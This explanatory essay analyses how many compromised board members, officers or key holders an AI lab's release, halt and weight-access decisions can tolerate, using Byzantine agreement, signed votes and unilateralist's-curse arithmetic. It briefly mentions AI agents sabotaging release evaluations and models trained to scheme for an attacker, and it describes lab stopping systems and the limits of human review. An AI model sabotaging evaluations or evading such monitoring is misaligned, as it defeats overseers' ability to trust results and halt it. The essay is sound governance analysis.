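# How many compromised overseers an AI lab's decision structure can tolerate

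## What does it mean for an overseer to be compromised?

AI labs are the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They employ thousands of people but leave their most serious decisions to very few. A board of directors may have seven members, a trust that elects directors five, and a safety committee two. Each of these people is an overseer, meaning someone whose vote, signature, key or report an important decision requires, or who can stop that decision. Overseers can take bribes, give in to threats, believe false reports or fail to turn up. At some number of such failures, the group will approve something it should have refused or become unable to decide. Computer scientists have spent more than forty years calculating that number for unreliable machines, and cryptographers have calculated it for people who share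 a key. Hardly anyone has done so for AI labs, so most figures for a particular lab have to come from applying these existing methods to its published rules.

The matter became public in the autumn of 2026. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked in *As Anthropic Goes Public* who at such a company "actually gets to say no" when commercial pressure and the safety mission conflict. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar interviewed for the article, had seen no explicit mandate for the board to have the final say over a dangerous release. Three weeks earlier, Sharma (2026) had put the same problem to investors in financial terms, asking in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* who can make an AI company miss its revenue target.

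Another reason, largely unrelated to the stock market, is that labs now hand much of their research to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, cite Anthropic's estimate that agents led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People still make the consequential decisions, though Pistillo and colleagues expect labs to begin delegating some of those soon. Until then, a few committees and officers account for a growing share of the remaining human control.

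### The decisions and who takes them

Six decisions matter most, and the best known is whether to release a model to the public. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision on safety, and a committee of the company's nonprofit parent can halt the release.

Internal use attracts less attention than external use. Staff also usually work with a new model before customers do, so OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with their own controls. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) illustrates the danger with a hypothetical case in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the company's next system, and some of them eventually begin to use it to gather power for themselves. A rule that covers only releases would not apply in this case, because the system is never released.

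Overseers also control access to the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the lab. These overseers are often engineers and holders of cryptographic keys, whom shareholders are unlikely to know.

Somebody may have to decide in the middle of the night whether to halt a training run. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the company's central stopping system ends model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, but that decision still has to come from a person or a standing rule. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes one such rule at OpenAI, under which a flagged process stops if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Continuing a run can need approval too. Under the guidelines in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier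 AI training*, a lab should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and presumably someone has to read and accept that documentation.

The board can remove the chief executive, so whoever chooses the directors has indirect influence over who holds that job. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed to sell shares to the public, describes a trust of "financially disinterested" members that elects a majority of the company's directors.

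The last of the six decisions is changing the rules themselves. It is the least conspicuous and possibly the most dangerous, since whoever controls it can abolish the safeguards on the other five. Large changes are hard. Anthropic, for example, would need substantial agreement from several parties to alter its structure, as Stokel-Walker reports. Small changes can be easy. At most companies, "weakening oversight of AI agents" might mean changing a settings file, yet Pistillo and colleagues count it among the decisions whose effects could be severe or hard to reverse.

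The groups that make these decisions differ in size and in who pays them. In October 2026, the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board had two members, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story carried by KSL. At G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, a four-member governance board oversees the frontier models. According to the member list quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), all four are company officers: the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel.

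### How an overseer fails

An overseer is compromised if they no longer act on honest judgment or no longer control their own vote. The five cases are deception, coercion, bribery, secret loyalty and impersonation. The definition excludes absence and honest error, though these can ruin a decision just as easily.

An absent overseer may be ill or travelling, or may have resigned without a successor. Absence sounds harmless, yet it can change how many votes a decision takes. In early October 2026, before the listing, Anthropic's board had seven seats, one of them vacant, and the chief executive broke ties, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong. With seven directors voting, a majority takes four. With six, three are enough, provided the chief executive is one of them. (That last figure is a calculation from the rules loops describes; loops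 does not give it.)

A mistaken overseer has true information and judges it honestly, but reaches the wrong conclusion. Fortune (2026) reported on researchers who worry about this in people appointed to guard a company's mission. They call it the "Ben & Jerry's risk", after the ice cream maker whose independent directors had the power to override its owner, Unilever, to protect the brand's social mission. They fear that such guardians may bring about the exact opposite of what they set out to do, even if nobody corrupts them.

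Deception is harder to classify. A deceived overseer judges as honestly as a mistaken one, but someone else has chosen the facts and so, in a sense, cast the vote. Former OpenAI directors have testified that the chief executive, Sam Altman, misled them, as Fortune also reported. Overseers can also be deceived without a dishonest executive. Directors and committee members see very little of a lab's work first-hand, and the people who brief them do not see much more. According to figures that Pistillo and colleagues collected, Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people review about 50 of them after AI systems have filtered and summarised them. Those 50 represent at most about 0.0001% of all agent activity. An AI agent with aims of its own could sabotage the evaluations used to make a release decision, and every human in the chain would then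 pass on the false result in good faith.

A coerced overseer votes under threat, whether to a career, a family or a visa, and a bribed one votes for a reward. Bribery can be hard to distinguish from a conflict of interest, because a lab's overseers often stand to gain legally from a decision to go ahead. Many of the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation also sit on the board of its commercial company, and the tax scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." An overseer who leans towards release because they own shares has a conflict of interest. It becomes bribery when somebody offers the reward in exchange for the vote. Anthropic's requirement that its trustees be financially disinterested addresses conflicts of interest but not secret payments.

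A secretly loyal overseer is someone who, out of conviction or old allegiance, serves a foreign government, a rival company, or a faction inside the lab. (Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, use "secret loyalties" differently, for AI models trained to scheme on an attacker's behalf.) Such loyalty can last, and *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) points out that some human insiders concealed their malicious actions for decades, which is longer than any AI lab has existed.

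Impersonation differs from the other kinds of compromise because the overseer does nothing. Someone who steals the overseer's password or signing key can vote in the overseer's name. Banerjee and Aarne open with an invented example set in late 2028. Chinese intelligence officers send deceptive emails to staff at a leading AI company, take over the accounts of several loyal and competent engineers, and use what they find there to corrupt the next model's training data.

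Mistaken, deceived, coerced, bribed, disloyal and impersonated overseers all appear in a meeting's minutes as a yes or no beside the right name. An absent overseer has no recorded vote, but neither does a bribed one who arranges to miss the meeting. A second check can distinguish some of these cases. Phoning the overseer exposes impersonation, since the real person never voted. Showing the true figures to a deceived overseer should change their vote, whereas a mistaken overseer has already seen them. Bribed and disloyal overseers are harder to identify because they will give the same respectable reasons an honest colleague might, and a coerced overseer may do the same. A bribe leaves a payment to trace and a threat leaves a person who made it, but a loyalty that predates the job may leave no evidence.

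A group that cannot tell which of its members are compromised, and so cannot exclude them from the vote, can choose a voting rule that gives the right result even when some members are working against it.

### Counting the failures

Most of these rules are k-of-n rules, under which an act goes ahead once k of n named people approve it. A board of seven that decides by a majority of all its members follows a 4-of-7 rule, and a chief executive who decides alone follows a 1-of-1 rule.

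Such a rule can fail in two ways. A wrongful action occurs when the structure approves something that its honest, informed members would have refused. If faked test results mislead a board into unanimously approving a release, the board has committed a wrongful action, even though every director voted in good conscience. Deadlock occurs when the structure cannot make a decision that its honest, informed members want. What each failure looks like in practice depends on the decision.

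| Decision | Wrongful action | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model | A dangerous model reaches the public | A model fit for release stays unused |
| Internal use | A few insiders get unsupervised use of a powerful model | Staff cannot work with a model they need, for instance to test it |
| Access to weights | Someone copies the weights for a thief | Nobody can move or restore the weights |
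| Halting a run | A sound run stops, at great expense | A dangerous run continues |
| Removing the chief executive | The board dismisses a good one at an outsider's bidding | The board cannot dismiss a bad one |
| Changing the rules | A safeguard disappears | A faulty rule stays in force |

For most of these decisions, a wrongful action is probably worse than a deadlock. Halting a run is the clear exception, because a deadlock leaves a dangerous model running.

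Two numbers describe how much corruption a decision rule can tolerate. The capture number is the fewest corrupted people who can force a wrongful action, and the blocking number is the fewest people who can cause deadlock by refusing or being absent. Under a k-of-n rule, the capture number is k. The blocking number is n − k + 1, because when that many people withhold approval, only k − 1 remain to give it.

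Suppose three officers control the copying of a model's weights, and any two of them can approve a copy. One officer takes a bribe and requests a copy for a thief. The other two refuse, so no copy is made. The same officer then tries to block a legitimate backup, but the other two approve it themselves. If a second officer takes a bribe, the pair can approve the theft or block the backup. The number of corrupt officers needed to force an approval (the capture number) and the number needed to prevent one (the blocking number) are both two, so the rule tolerates one corrupt officer.

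How an overseer fails affects this count. Suppose one of the three officers is bribed and another is away. The bribed officer cannot approve the theft alone, and the honest officer cannot approve the backup alone, so the group is deadlocked. If the absent officer returns and the thief deceives them with a forged request, the theft goes through with only one officer bribed. Under a fixed k-of-n rule, an absent overseer therefore counts towards the blocking number but never towards the capture number, while a deceived overseer can count towards either. Computer scientists take the worst case as their standard, a member who may do anything, and call it a Byzantine fault.

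### What the count leaves out

A capture number doesn't measure how likely capture is. Four trustees with no stake in the company and four employees with most of their wealth in its shares have the same capture number, though few people would think the two groups equally easy to bribe.

The capture number also doesn't show whether overseers fail separately. If a rule required three of G42's four officers to agree, the capture number would be three, but all four work for the same company, and an employer who wanted a particular answer could pressure all of them at once. Spreading false information takes even less effort. If every member of a committee relies on the same summary of the same tests, one falsified summary deceives them all, regardless of k.

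Finally, the arithmetic depends on someone carrying out the decision. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. Four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure, he returned, and most of the directors who had removed him were on their way out. Technical systems can also fail to carry out a decision. Olivier (2026), in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, reported that one of the incidents behind OpenAI's new stopping system was an alert that failed to trigger the expected halt. To address this risk, Sharma advises boards to decide in advance who may override a pause, to record that person's name and reasons before the release, and to set the consequences for a manager who goes ahead without permission.

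## How many compromised members can a single vote survive?

Under a k-of-n rule, an action needs votes from at least k of the n members. Assume the worst case, where f compromised members coordinate and vote for whatever does the most harm. If the honest members all judge correctly, the committee avoids wrongful action as long as f is at most k − 1, and avoids deadlock as long as f is at most n − k.

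A rule must meet both conditions, so the number of compromised members it tolerates is the smaller of k − 1 and n − k. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) proves the same two conditions, as a special case of a wider theorem, for computer systems that act once they have a set number of signed approvals.

Each additional required vote raises k − 1 by one and lowers n − k by one, so the smaller of the two is largest at a bare majority, where the two are closest.

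| Members | Bare majority | Tolerated at a bare majority | Tolerated with one more vote required | Tolerated under unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 9 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

Adding two seats to a board lets it tolerate one more compromised member. A board of eight tolerates three, the same number as a board of seven.

On a board of seven, a four-vote rule tolerates three compromised directors, since it takes four to force a decision and four to block one. If the rule requires five votes, an outsider has to corrupt five directors to force a decision but only three to block one, so the tolerance drops to two. Unanimity gives the best protection against wrongful action, because all seven directors would have to be corrupt, but its tolerance is zero because any one of them can block any decision. Whether that protection is worth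 the risk of obstruction depends on the act, so a lab might sensibly choose different thresholds for releasing a model and for halting one.

These figures all assume that every member sees the same votes. A director who can report a yes vote to one colleague and a no vote to another is more dangerous than one who can only vote the wrong way.

### Three generals and one traitor

Computer scientists ran into this problem while building redundant machines for aircraft and missile defence. The usual design had three processors compute the same thing and take a majority vote. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) proved that such a system cannot tolerate one faulty processor. Leslie Lamport recalled in a later note that people had generally assumed it could, as the table suggests for a 2-of-3 rule. In the paper, processors exchange messages in pairs,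 and a faulty one may report different clock readings to its two neighbours.

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) retold the result as a story about an army camped around an enemy city. A commander uses messengers to send his lieutenants an order to attack or retreat. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

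Suppose a loyal commander orders two lieutenants to attack, but Lieutenant 2 is a traitor. Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, but Lieutenant 2 tells him the order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 has to attack, because the commander is loyal and ordered it.

Now suppose the commander is the traitor, and he tells Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 2, who is loyal this time, truthfully tells Lieutenant 1 that his order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 has heard the same two messages as before, so he can't tell the two situations apart and must attack in both. Lieutenant 2 reasons the same way about his own order and retreats, so one traitor among three has sent the two loyal officers in opposite directions.

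A committee chair can tell one director that the committee has approved a release and tell another that it has refused. When the directors compare what they heard, each has only the other's word against the chair's.

The trick fails with a fourth general. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what order he received, then follows the majority of the three reports he holds. If one lieutenant lies, the two loyal ones still hold two true reports each. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they hold the same three reports and reach the same result. They need a default if the reports have no majority or no order arrives, and Lamport and colleagues choose retreat, which a lab would call failing closed.

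The general bound follows from the case of three generals. Suppose a scheme let 3f generals cope with f traitors. Three generals could then use it by dividing the 3f roles into three groups of f and each acting out one group. A single traitor would corrupt only f roles, which the scheme can handle by assumption, so three generals could cope with one traitor. They can't, so no such scheme exists, and a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to survive f traitors. Pease and colleagues also proved that no number of extra rounds of messages helps a smaller group.

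By this standard, a board of seven tolerates two compromised members, not the three given in the table. Even then, the procedure would be impractical for a board to carry out by telephone. With seven generals and two traitors, it takes three rounds and up to 120 messages (calculated from Lamport and colleagues' formula), most of them of the form "A told me that B told him".

### What signatures change

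Lieutenant 1 could not prove what the commander had told him, but he could if every order carried a signature that nobody can forge. Suppose the traitorous commander signs "attack" for one lieutenant and "retreat" for the other. Once each lieutenant forwards his copy to the other, both have two contradictory orders signed by the commander, so they know he is the traitor. Because they have the same evidence, any rule they agreed on beforehand, such as retreating when the orders conflict, leads them to the same action.

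With signatures, three generals can therefore tolerate one traitor, and larger groups can tolerate any number. Katz (2021) explains in *Broadcast and Byzantine Agreement* that a group without prior setup can tolerate corruption in fewer than a third of its members, but if everyone's public keys are on file beforehand, it can tolerate any number of corrupt members short of the whole group.

That result is about passing on one person's message faithfully. When a committee votes, its loyal members must also outnumber the traitors, so tolerating f traitors takes 2f + 1 members, the figure Lamport's note gives for signed messages. Signatures therefore bring the committee's tolerance back up to that of an ordinary majority vote.

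But they do so only if the committee also has deadlines. The generals need to notice when a message has failed to arrive, and without a deadline they can't tell a silent traitor from an honest colleague whose reply is late. To be sure of acting without deadlines, a group must be able to proceed without f of its members, so k can be at most n − f. The f members it did not wait for may all be honest, while f of those who did reply may be traitors. Another set of k members may also be approving something incompatible at the same time.

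Two contradictory decisions cannot both pass if any two approving groups share an honest member, because an honest member will not sign both. Two groups of k people drawn from n must share at least 2k − n members, so at least one shared member is honest if 2k − n > f. If any n − f members must be able to act, k = n − f and the condition becomes n > 3f. *Making Speculative BFT Resilient with Trusted Monotonic Counters* (2019) builds its lower bound from the same two requirements, that any n − f members can act and that any two approving groups share an honest member.

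With the minimum of 3f + 1 members, where f is the number of traitors, the threshold has to be 2f + 1. Any two groups of that size share at least 2(2f + 1) − (3f + 1) = f + 1 members, one more than the number of traitors. He and Yu confirm that no other threshold works with 3f + 1 members, even though every message in their model is signed.

The difference is large for a board of seven. The last column below combines He and Yu's three conditions (no forced approval, no deadlock, no rival approvals). The numbers are calculated from their inequalities.

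| Approvals needed, of 7 | Tolerated when all see the same votes | Smallest overlap of two approving groups | Tolerated when approvals come in separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

A bare majority is the best rule when directors vote in a meeting, but it is among the worst when they sign approvals separately. Suppose a seven-member board needs four signatures to name an interim chief executive. Three honest directors sign for one candidate, three other honest directors sign for another, and the seventh signs for both. Each candidate now has four valid signatures. A 5-of-7 rule would have prevented this, because the two groups of signers would have had to share at least three members. Enlarging the board helps less than one might expect. When approvals come in separately, a nine-member board still tolerates only two compromised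 members, and tolerating three requires ten members.

### Which case is a committee in?

The simple formula applies to a committee that meets in one room, votes by show of hands on one written text and keeps one set of minutes, because no member can appear to vote yes to one colleague and no to another. Most formal board votes at AI labs presumably work this way.

The generals' problem appears when members receive separate briefings, when somebody collects approvals one at a time, or when two groups each claim to be the legitimate committee. A chief executive who calls five directors in turn and tells each that the others have already agreed is doing what the traitorous commander did. Dishonest voters can have a similar effect. *Declarative distributed algorithms as axiomatic theories in three-valued modal logic over semitopologies* (2025) describes a ballot in which some participants send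 "true" to part of the group and "false" to the rest, so the honest participants may disagree about which side won.

Preventing a member from telling different people different things does not require a full meeting. *On the Price of Equivocation in Byzantine Agreement* points out that this kind of lie involves a liar and two honest listeners, so the liar loses the opportunity if every message reaches at least two listeners at once. Considine, Levin and Metcalf (2000), in *Byzantine Agreement with Faulty Majority using Bounded Broadcast*, report that more than two-thirds of the group must be honest when members can only send private one-to-one messages. When a member can address any two others simultaneously, an honest majority is enough, a result they credit to Fitzi and Maurer.

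A lab could apply this lesson fairly easily. A committee that has to decide at short notice could forbid one-to-one approvals and use a group call or a shared thread instead. It could also require that no approval takes effect until all members, including those who did not sign, have seen the full text and the list of signatures. If a director signed two rival resolutions, the other members would then see both.

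In many real groups, only some members sign their votes. An engineer may approve a change with a hardware key, which leaves a signature that others can check, while a director approves by telephone, which does not. The theory for such groups is recent, and *Byzantine Consensus in the Partially Authenticated Setting* (2026) describes itself as the first systematic study of groups in which only some members have registered keys. Until a lab knows how many compromised members its mixed group can tolerate, it would be prudent to treat the group as one without signatures.

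### When members are not alike

So far we have treated all members alike and assumed that any f of them might be corrupt. This assumption fits poorly when three members of a board report to a fourth. The cryptographers Martin Hirt and Ueli Maurer replaced the number f with a list of groups, called an adversary structure, in work that includes *Player simulation and general adversary structures in perfect multiparty computation*. *General Adversaries in Unconditional Multi-Party Computation* defines an adversary structure as the set of all groups of participants who may cheat together without breaking the system's security. The designer lists the groups that could plausibly be corrupt at the same time, then looks for a rule that stays secure if any one of them is corrupt.

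Suppose a release committee consists of the chief executive, three officers who report to him, and three outsiders. The designer fears that all four insiders might be compromised together, and that one outsider might be corrupt as well. That would be five compromised members out of seven, and no k-of-7 rule tolerates more than three. But the committee can tolerate these five if any two outsiders can approve a release, because the corrupt outsider can neither approve one alone nor stop the other two from approving it. This rule ignores the insiders' votes, which may be uncomfortable, but their agreement is weak evidence for a release if all four could be compromised together.

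When everyone can see the vote, some rule can survive a given list of potentially compromised groups exactly when no two groups on the list together include the whole committee. Suppose groups A and B did. If A refused to vote, the committee could act only if B's members could approve things by themselves, and a corrupt B could use that same power to force a wrongful action. If members can tell different people different things and have no signatures, no three groups may together include the whole committee. When the list contains every group of f members, the committee needs more than 2f members in the first case and more than 3f in the second.

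Suppose the insiders and any one outsider could be compromised together. On a committee with three outsiders, no two of these possible groups include every member, but three of them do, so the committee passes the test for pairs and fails the test for triples. Setting the insiders aside leaves three outsiders, one of whom may be compromised, as in the three generals problem. If they confer only in private, the compromised outsider can tell the other two different things, and neither can be sure who is lying. The outsiders should therefore meet in one room, where they all hear the same statements.

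Guarding against a large corrupt group can mean no longer guarding against a smaller one. A committee of five that decides by majority survives any two corrupt members. If it also wants to survive A, B and C being corrupt together, it has to stop guarding against D and E being corrupt together, because those two groups include every member. No voting rule can protect a committee whose members might all be corrupt at once. G42's governance board would be in this position if G42 could sway all four officers on it at once.

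A board of seven has only 128 possible groups of members, counting the empty group and the full board, so a company secretary could go through the list in an afternoon. Writing down that three named colleagues might be bribed together, and then showing them the document, is more awkward.

### Agreement on the wrong decision

Lamport and colleagues' theorem about generals may apply only partly to a board. They prove that the loyal generals will agree. They also want to guarantee that a few traitors cannot talk the loyal generals into a bad plan, but they do not attempt to define one. Instead, they rely on a majority vote and argue that traitors can tip it only when loyal opinion is almost evenly split, "in which case neither decision could be called bad."

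Under the simple formula, a seven-member board can tolerate three compromised directors, but only in the best case, where every honest director recognises the bad proposal. If three honest directors think a model is too dangerous to release, three think it is safe, and a bribed seventh votes for release, that one bribe decides the vote. An even split among well-informed people about whether a model is safe looks like a good reason to hold it back.

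He and Yu's wider theorem also accounts for errors and absences among honest members. Let e be the maximum number of honest members who would wrongly endorse a bad proposal, and u the maximum number who would fail to support a good one, whether through absence, confusion or mistaken refusal. The committee avoids wrongful action if k is greater than f + e, and avoids deadlock if k is at most n − f − u. A 4-of-7 board with one bribed director can therefore tolerate at most two honest mistakes about a bad proposal, and at most two absences when voting on a good one.

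He and Yu had AI agents in mind. In their opening example, several AI validators review a request to give a software account the power to change a live system. Each validator reads the same evidence, follows the voting rules and signs once. Enough of them approve, and the change breaches a security boundary even though every signature is genuine. He and Yu call this the Honest Quorum Problem, where "honest" means only that the participants followed the procedure. They add that the participants need not be language models, and their definition also fits a conscientious committee with a misleading test report fairly well.

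They also prove that no way of counting votes can solve the problem alone. Two meetings can have the same names, signatures and evidence file, even though the model is safe in one and dangerous in the other in a way the file does not reveal. A rule that looks only at the votes must give the same answer both times, so it is wrong in one of them. To do better, a committee needs something beyond agreement, such as a mechanical check of the result, a trusted verifier, separate evidence, or a justified limit on e.

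He and Yu show how much e matters with a worked example that uses invented figures, not experimental results. They take seven validators, one of them a traitor. If the validators are copies of one AI model, they suppose as many as five might endorse the same bad change and two might fail to back a good one. The threshold would then have to be seven to keep out bad changes and no higher than four to let good ones through, so no threshold works. If the validators come from three different model families, they suppose two false endorsements and one failure, and only a threshold of five works. He and Yu warn that using different suppliers does not prove that errors are independent.

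deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, are more optimistic. They propose running 3f + 1 AI models side by side, preferably of different designs, and acting only when enough of them agree. Their proposal concerns the models themselves and not the people who oversee them, but one of their examples exposes the difficulty for both. A self-driving car has five decision modules. Four take an object on the road for a plastic bag, the fifth takes it for a person, and the car drives on. deVadoss and Artzt stipulate that it was a bag. Had it been a person, the votes would have been identical.

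Lamport and colleagues acknowledged this limit. Their method ensures that all processors use the same input, but a faulty radar may still supply nonsense, so they wrote that an important system needs several radars as well as several processors. For a release committee, the team that tests the model is the equivalent of the radar. Adding directors helps little if the lab has only one such team. A second team, with its own access to the model and its own way of reporting to the committee, would help more.

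The limit on honest error is much harder to establish for people than for software. He and Yu would estimate e by giving validators hundreds of cases with known answers, but boards make too few decisions for that. To show with 95% confidence that its honest members wrongly approve fewer than one dangerous proposal in twenty, a board would have to review about sixty dangerous proposals and reject them all (a standard statistical calculation, not one of He and Yu's results). No lab has such a record, and none should try to build one with real models. Rehearsals with planted evidence could supply some of the cases, as long as the directors did not know which ones were planted.

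## Should it take fewer people to stop a model than to release it?

A bare majority tolerates the most compromised members, but it is the best rule only if a lab minds wrongful action and deadlock equally, which it usually doesn't. Wrongly releasing a model is worse than deadlock because nobody can recall the model once its weights are public, while delaying a good model by a month loses a month of sales. When the vote is on whether to halt a model, deadlock is the worse error.

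Suppose each member of a five-person committee has an illustrative 5% chance of being compromised, independently of the others, and that honest members always judge correctly. The binomial formula then gives the chance that enough members are compromised to force an approval or to block one.

| Approvals needed, of 5 | Chance that compromised members can force approval | Chance that they can block it |
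|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

If any one member can approve a release, there is a 23% chance that a corrupt member can release a dangerous model alone. If all five must approve, that risk almost disappears, but there is a 23% chance that a corrupt member can hold up every good model. The one-vote rule looks much better for halting a model, because corrupt members could prevent a needed halt only if all five were corrupt, and the chance of that is 1 in 3.2 million.

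With the same figures, raising the release threshold from three votes to four matters in only two cases. If exactly three members are compromised, they can no longer force a release, and if exactly two are, they can now block one. Two is 19 times as likely as three, because each member is 19 times as likely to be honest as compromised. So if good and bad proposals are equally common, requiring a fourth vote is worthwhile only when a wrongful release does more than 19 times the damage of blocking a good one. For a fifth vote, the ratio must exceed about 6,900. For a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, the ratio is probably above 19 and might be above 6,900.

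By the same calculation, a one-person halt seems hard to justify. It is better than a two-person halt only if missing a necessary halt is more than about 6,900 times as bad as ordering a needless one. Because sound runs are far more common than dangerous ones, the ratio would have to be even higher.

But this assumes that all five members are awake. Suppose a run goes wrong at three in the morning, when each honest member has a 50% chance of answering the phone, while compromised members are always available to do harm. A halt now fails 55% of the time if it needs three members, 22% if it needs two, and 4% if it needs only one. The figure of 6,900 drops to about 1.1. The case for letting one person stop a run therefore depends much more on the risk that honest members can't be reached than on the risk that members are compromised.

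### Honest people who disagree

Committees also make both errors when nobody is corrupt. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared a hierarchy, in which a project needs approval from two evaluators in turn, with a polyarchy, in which either evaluator can approve it alone. Suppose each evaluator approves 80% of good projects and 20% of bad ones (figures chosen here for illustration). The hierarchy then approves 64% of good projects and 4% of bad ones, while the polyarchy approves 96% and 36%. Which does better depends on how many of the projects are good and how bad each kind of error is.

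Letting anyone act alone gets worse quickly as the group grows. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) describes several people who all want the common good and can each take a step without the others' consent. Each estimates the step's value, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive, so the most optimistic person decides for everyone. Auctions have a similar problem, the "winner's curse", in which the winning bidder may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less (Armstrong, 2016, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*).

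In their model, everyone is honest, and each person sees the step's true value V plus an independent error. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that at least one of N people wrongly favours a harmful step is 1 − F(−V)^N. If a release has a true value of −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, one person would approve it about 16% of the time. The chance of release is about 58% if any one of five people can release the model, and 3% if three of the five must agree (calculated from the model).

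Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so and hadn't. Austin reportedly thought that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but they went on to destroy large areas of farmland. Publishing model weights is similar in that one person's optimism is enough to make it happen and nobody can undo it. An engineer who can copy the weights without help can release them, whatever the release committee's voting rule.

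The curse applies to halts too. Bostrom and colleagues call the case in which any one person can spoil a project "formally equivalent" to the case in which any one person can start it, with the sign reversed. Their example is a Norse myth in which the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr only if everything in the world weeps for him, and one giantess refuses. If continuing a sound run has a true value of +1 and any one of five honest overseers can stop it, at least one will want to about 58% of the time.

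Stopping a model and releasing it differ in how much harm a mistake does. Bostrom and colleagues say the unilateralist's curse is milder when people can undo the action, although they still expect waste and perhaps a tug-of-war between people who disagree. Their first remedy is for everyone to share information and reasoning before anyone acts. A halt gives overseers time to do this, which a release may take away.

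They also suggest that each person allow for being the outlier. An overseer about to stop a run would ask whether it would still seem dangerous if the other four had looked at it and all thought it safe. In one version of their model, people deciding whether to act alone should wait until their estimate exceeds 0.54 in a group of two, or 1 in a group of four. This seems like a good habit for someone with an hour to think, but it would serve an engineer badly while an AI agent is attacking a server.

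Another way to avoid the unilateralist's curse is to let one arbitrary member decide. Bostrom and colleagues use the tallest member as their example, and a lab could use whoever is on duty. The chance of needlessly halting that sound run would fall from 58% to 16%. But if only the duty officer could halt a run, there would be a 5% chance that the officer is compromised and lets a dangerous run continue. A reasonable middle ground is to expect the duty officer to decide but allow the other four to step in.

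*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes the case against acting alone. It points out that the journal version of that case, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), concedes that history does not clearly support the proposed restraint. That is a fair objection to a general rule of conformity, but a weaker argument for letting anyone release a model alone. A lab can preserve some room for dissent by letting individuals stop a model, which is usually easier to undo than releasing one.

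### If nobody decides

Suppose a committee of five needs three votes to act on a run that may be dangerous. Two members want to stop the run, two want to continue it, and one is absent. A motion to stop the run would fail, so the run would continue, but a motion to continue it would also fail, so the run would stop. Whoever words the motion therefore decides the outcome.

A lab therefore needs to decide before an emergency whether a run stops or continues by default. Under OpenAI's guidelines on safety documentation, the natural default is to stop the run unless someone can make the case for continuing it. OpenAI presents full safety cases, meaning structured arguments backed by evidence, as something to work towards.

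Control Room, OpenAI's stopping system, builds this default into software. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, a monitoring system sends Control Room the ID of a job that should stop. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it does not. The refusal can be delayed by up to 35 seconds because the software keeps a temporary copy of earlier permissions.

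If Control Room breaks down, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses every request until the service returns. A saboteur who disables the system therefore stops the models instead of freeing them. This safeguard covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company is extending it to other research. Public services have separate shutdown arrangements, which makes sense because customers may depend on a model that has been working properly for months.

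Failing closed creates a different weakness. If a fault in one system can stop every frontier job, anyone who can cause that fault has a veto over the lab's research, even if the formal rules don't give them one. OpenAI says it built Control Room to keep working when other systems fail, which should make such a veto harder to get. An emergency bypass would also help, but the lab would have to decide how many people could use it.

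Several people and some software can trigger a halt at OpenAI. Monitoring models can pause a job themselves if the risk looks serious enough. Otherwise, according to The Next Web (2026), automated alerts go to researchers and security engineers, who have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. OpenAI eventually wants shutdown to be fully automatic for severe problems. A bill in the US Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would also let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain incidents. It was still in committee in early September.

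The 30-minute rule fails closed, but slowly. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the monitoring tools are meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Investigation may take another 30 minutes and Control Room another 35 seconds, so a dangerous job could run for about an hour after detection without anyone breaking a rule.

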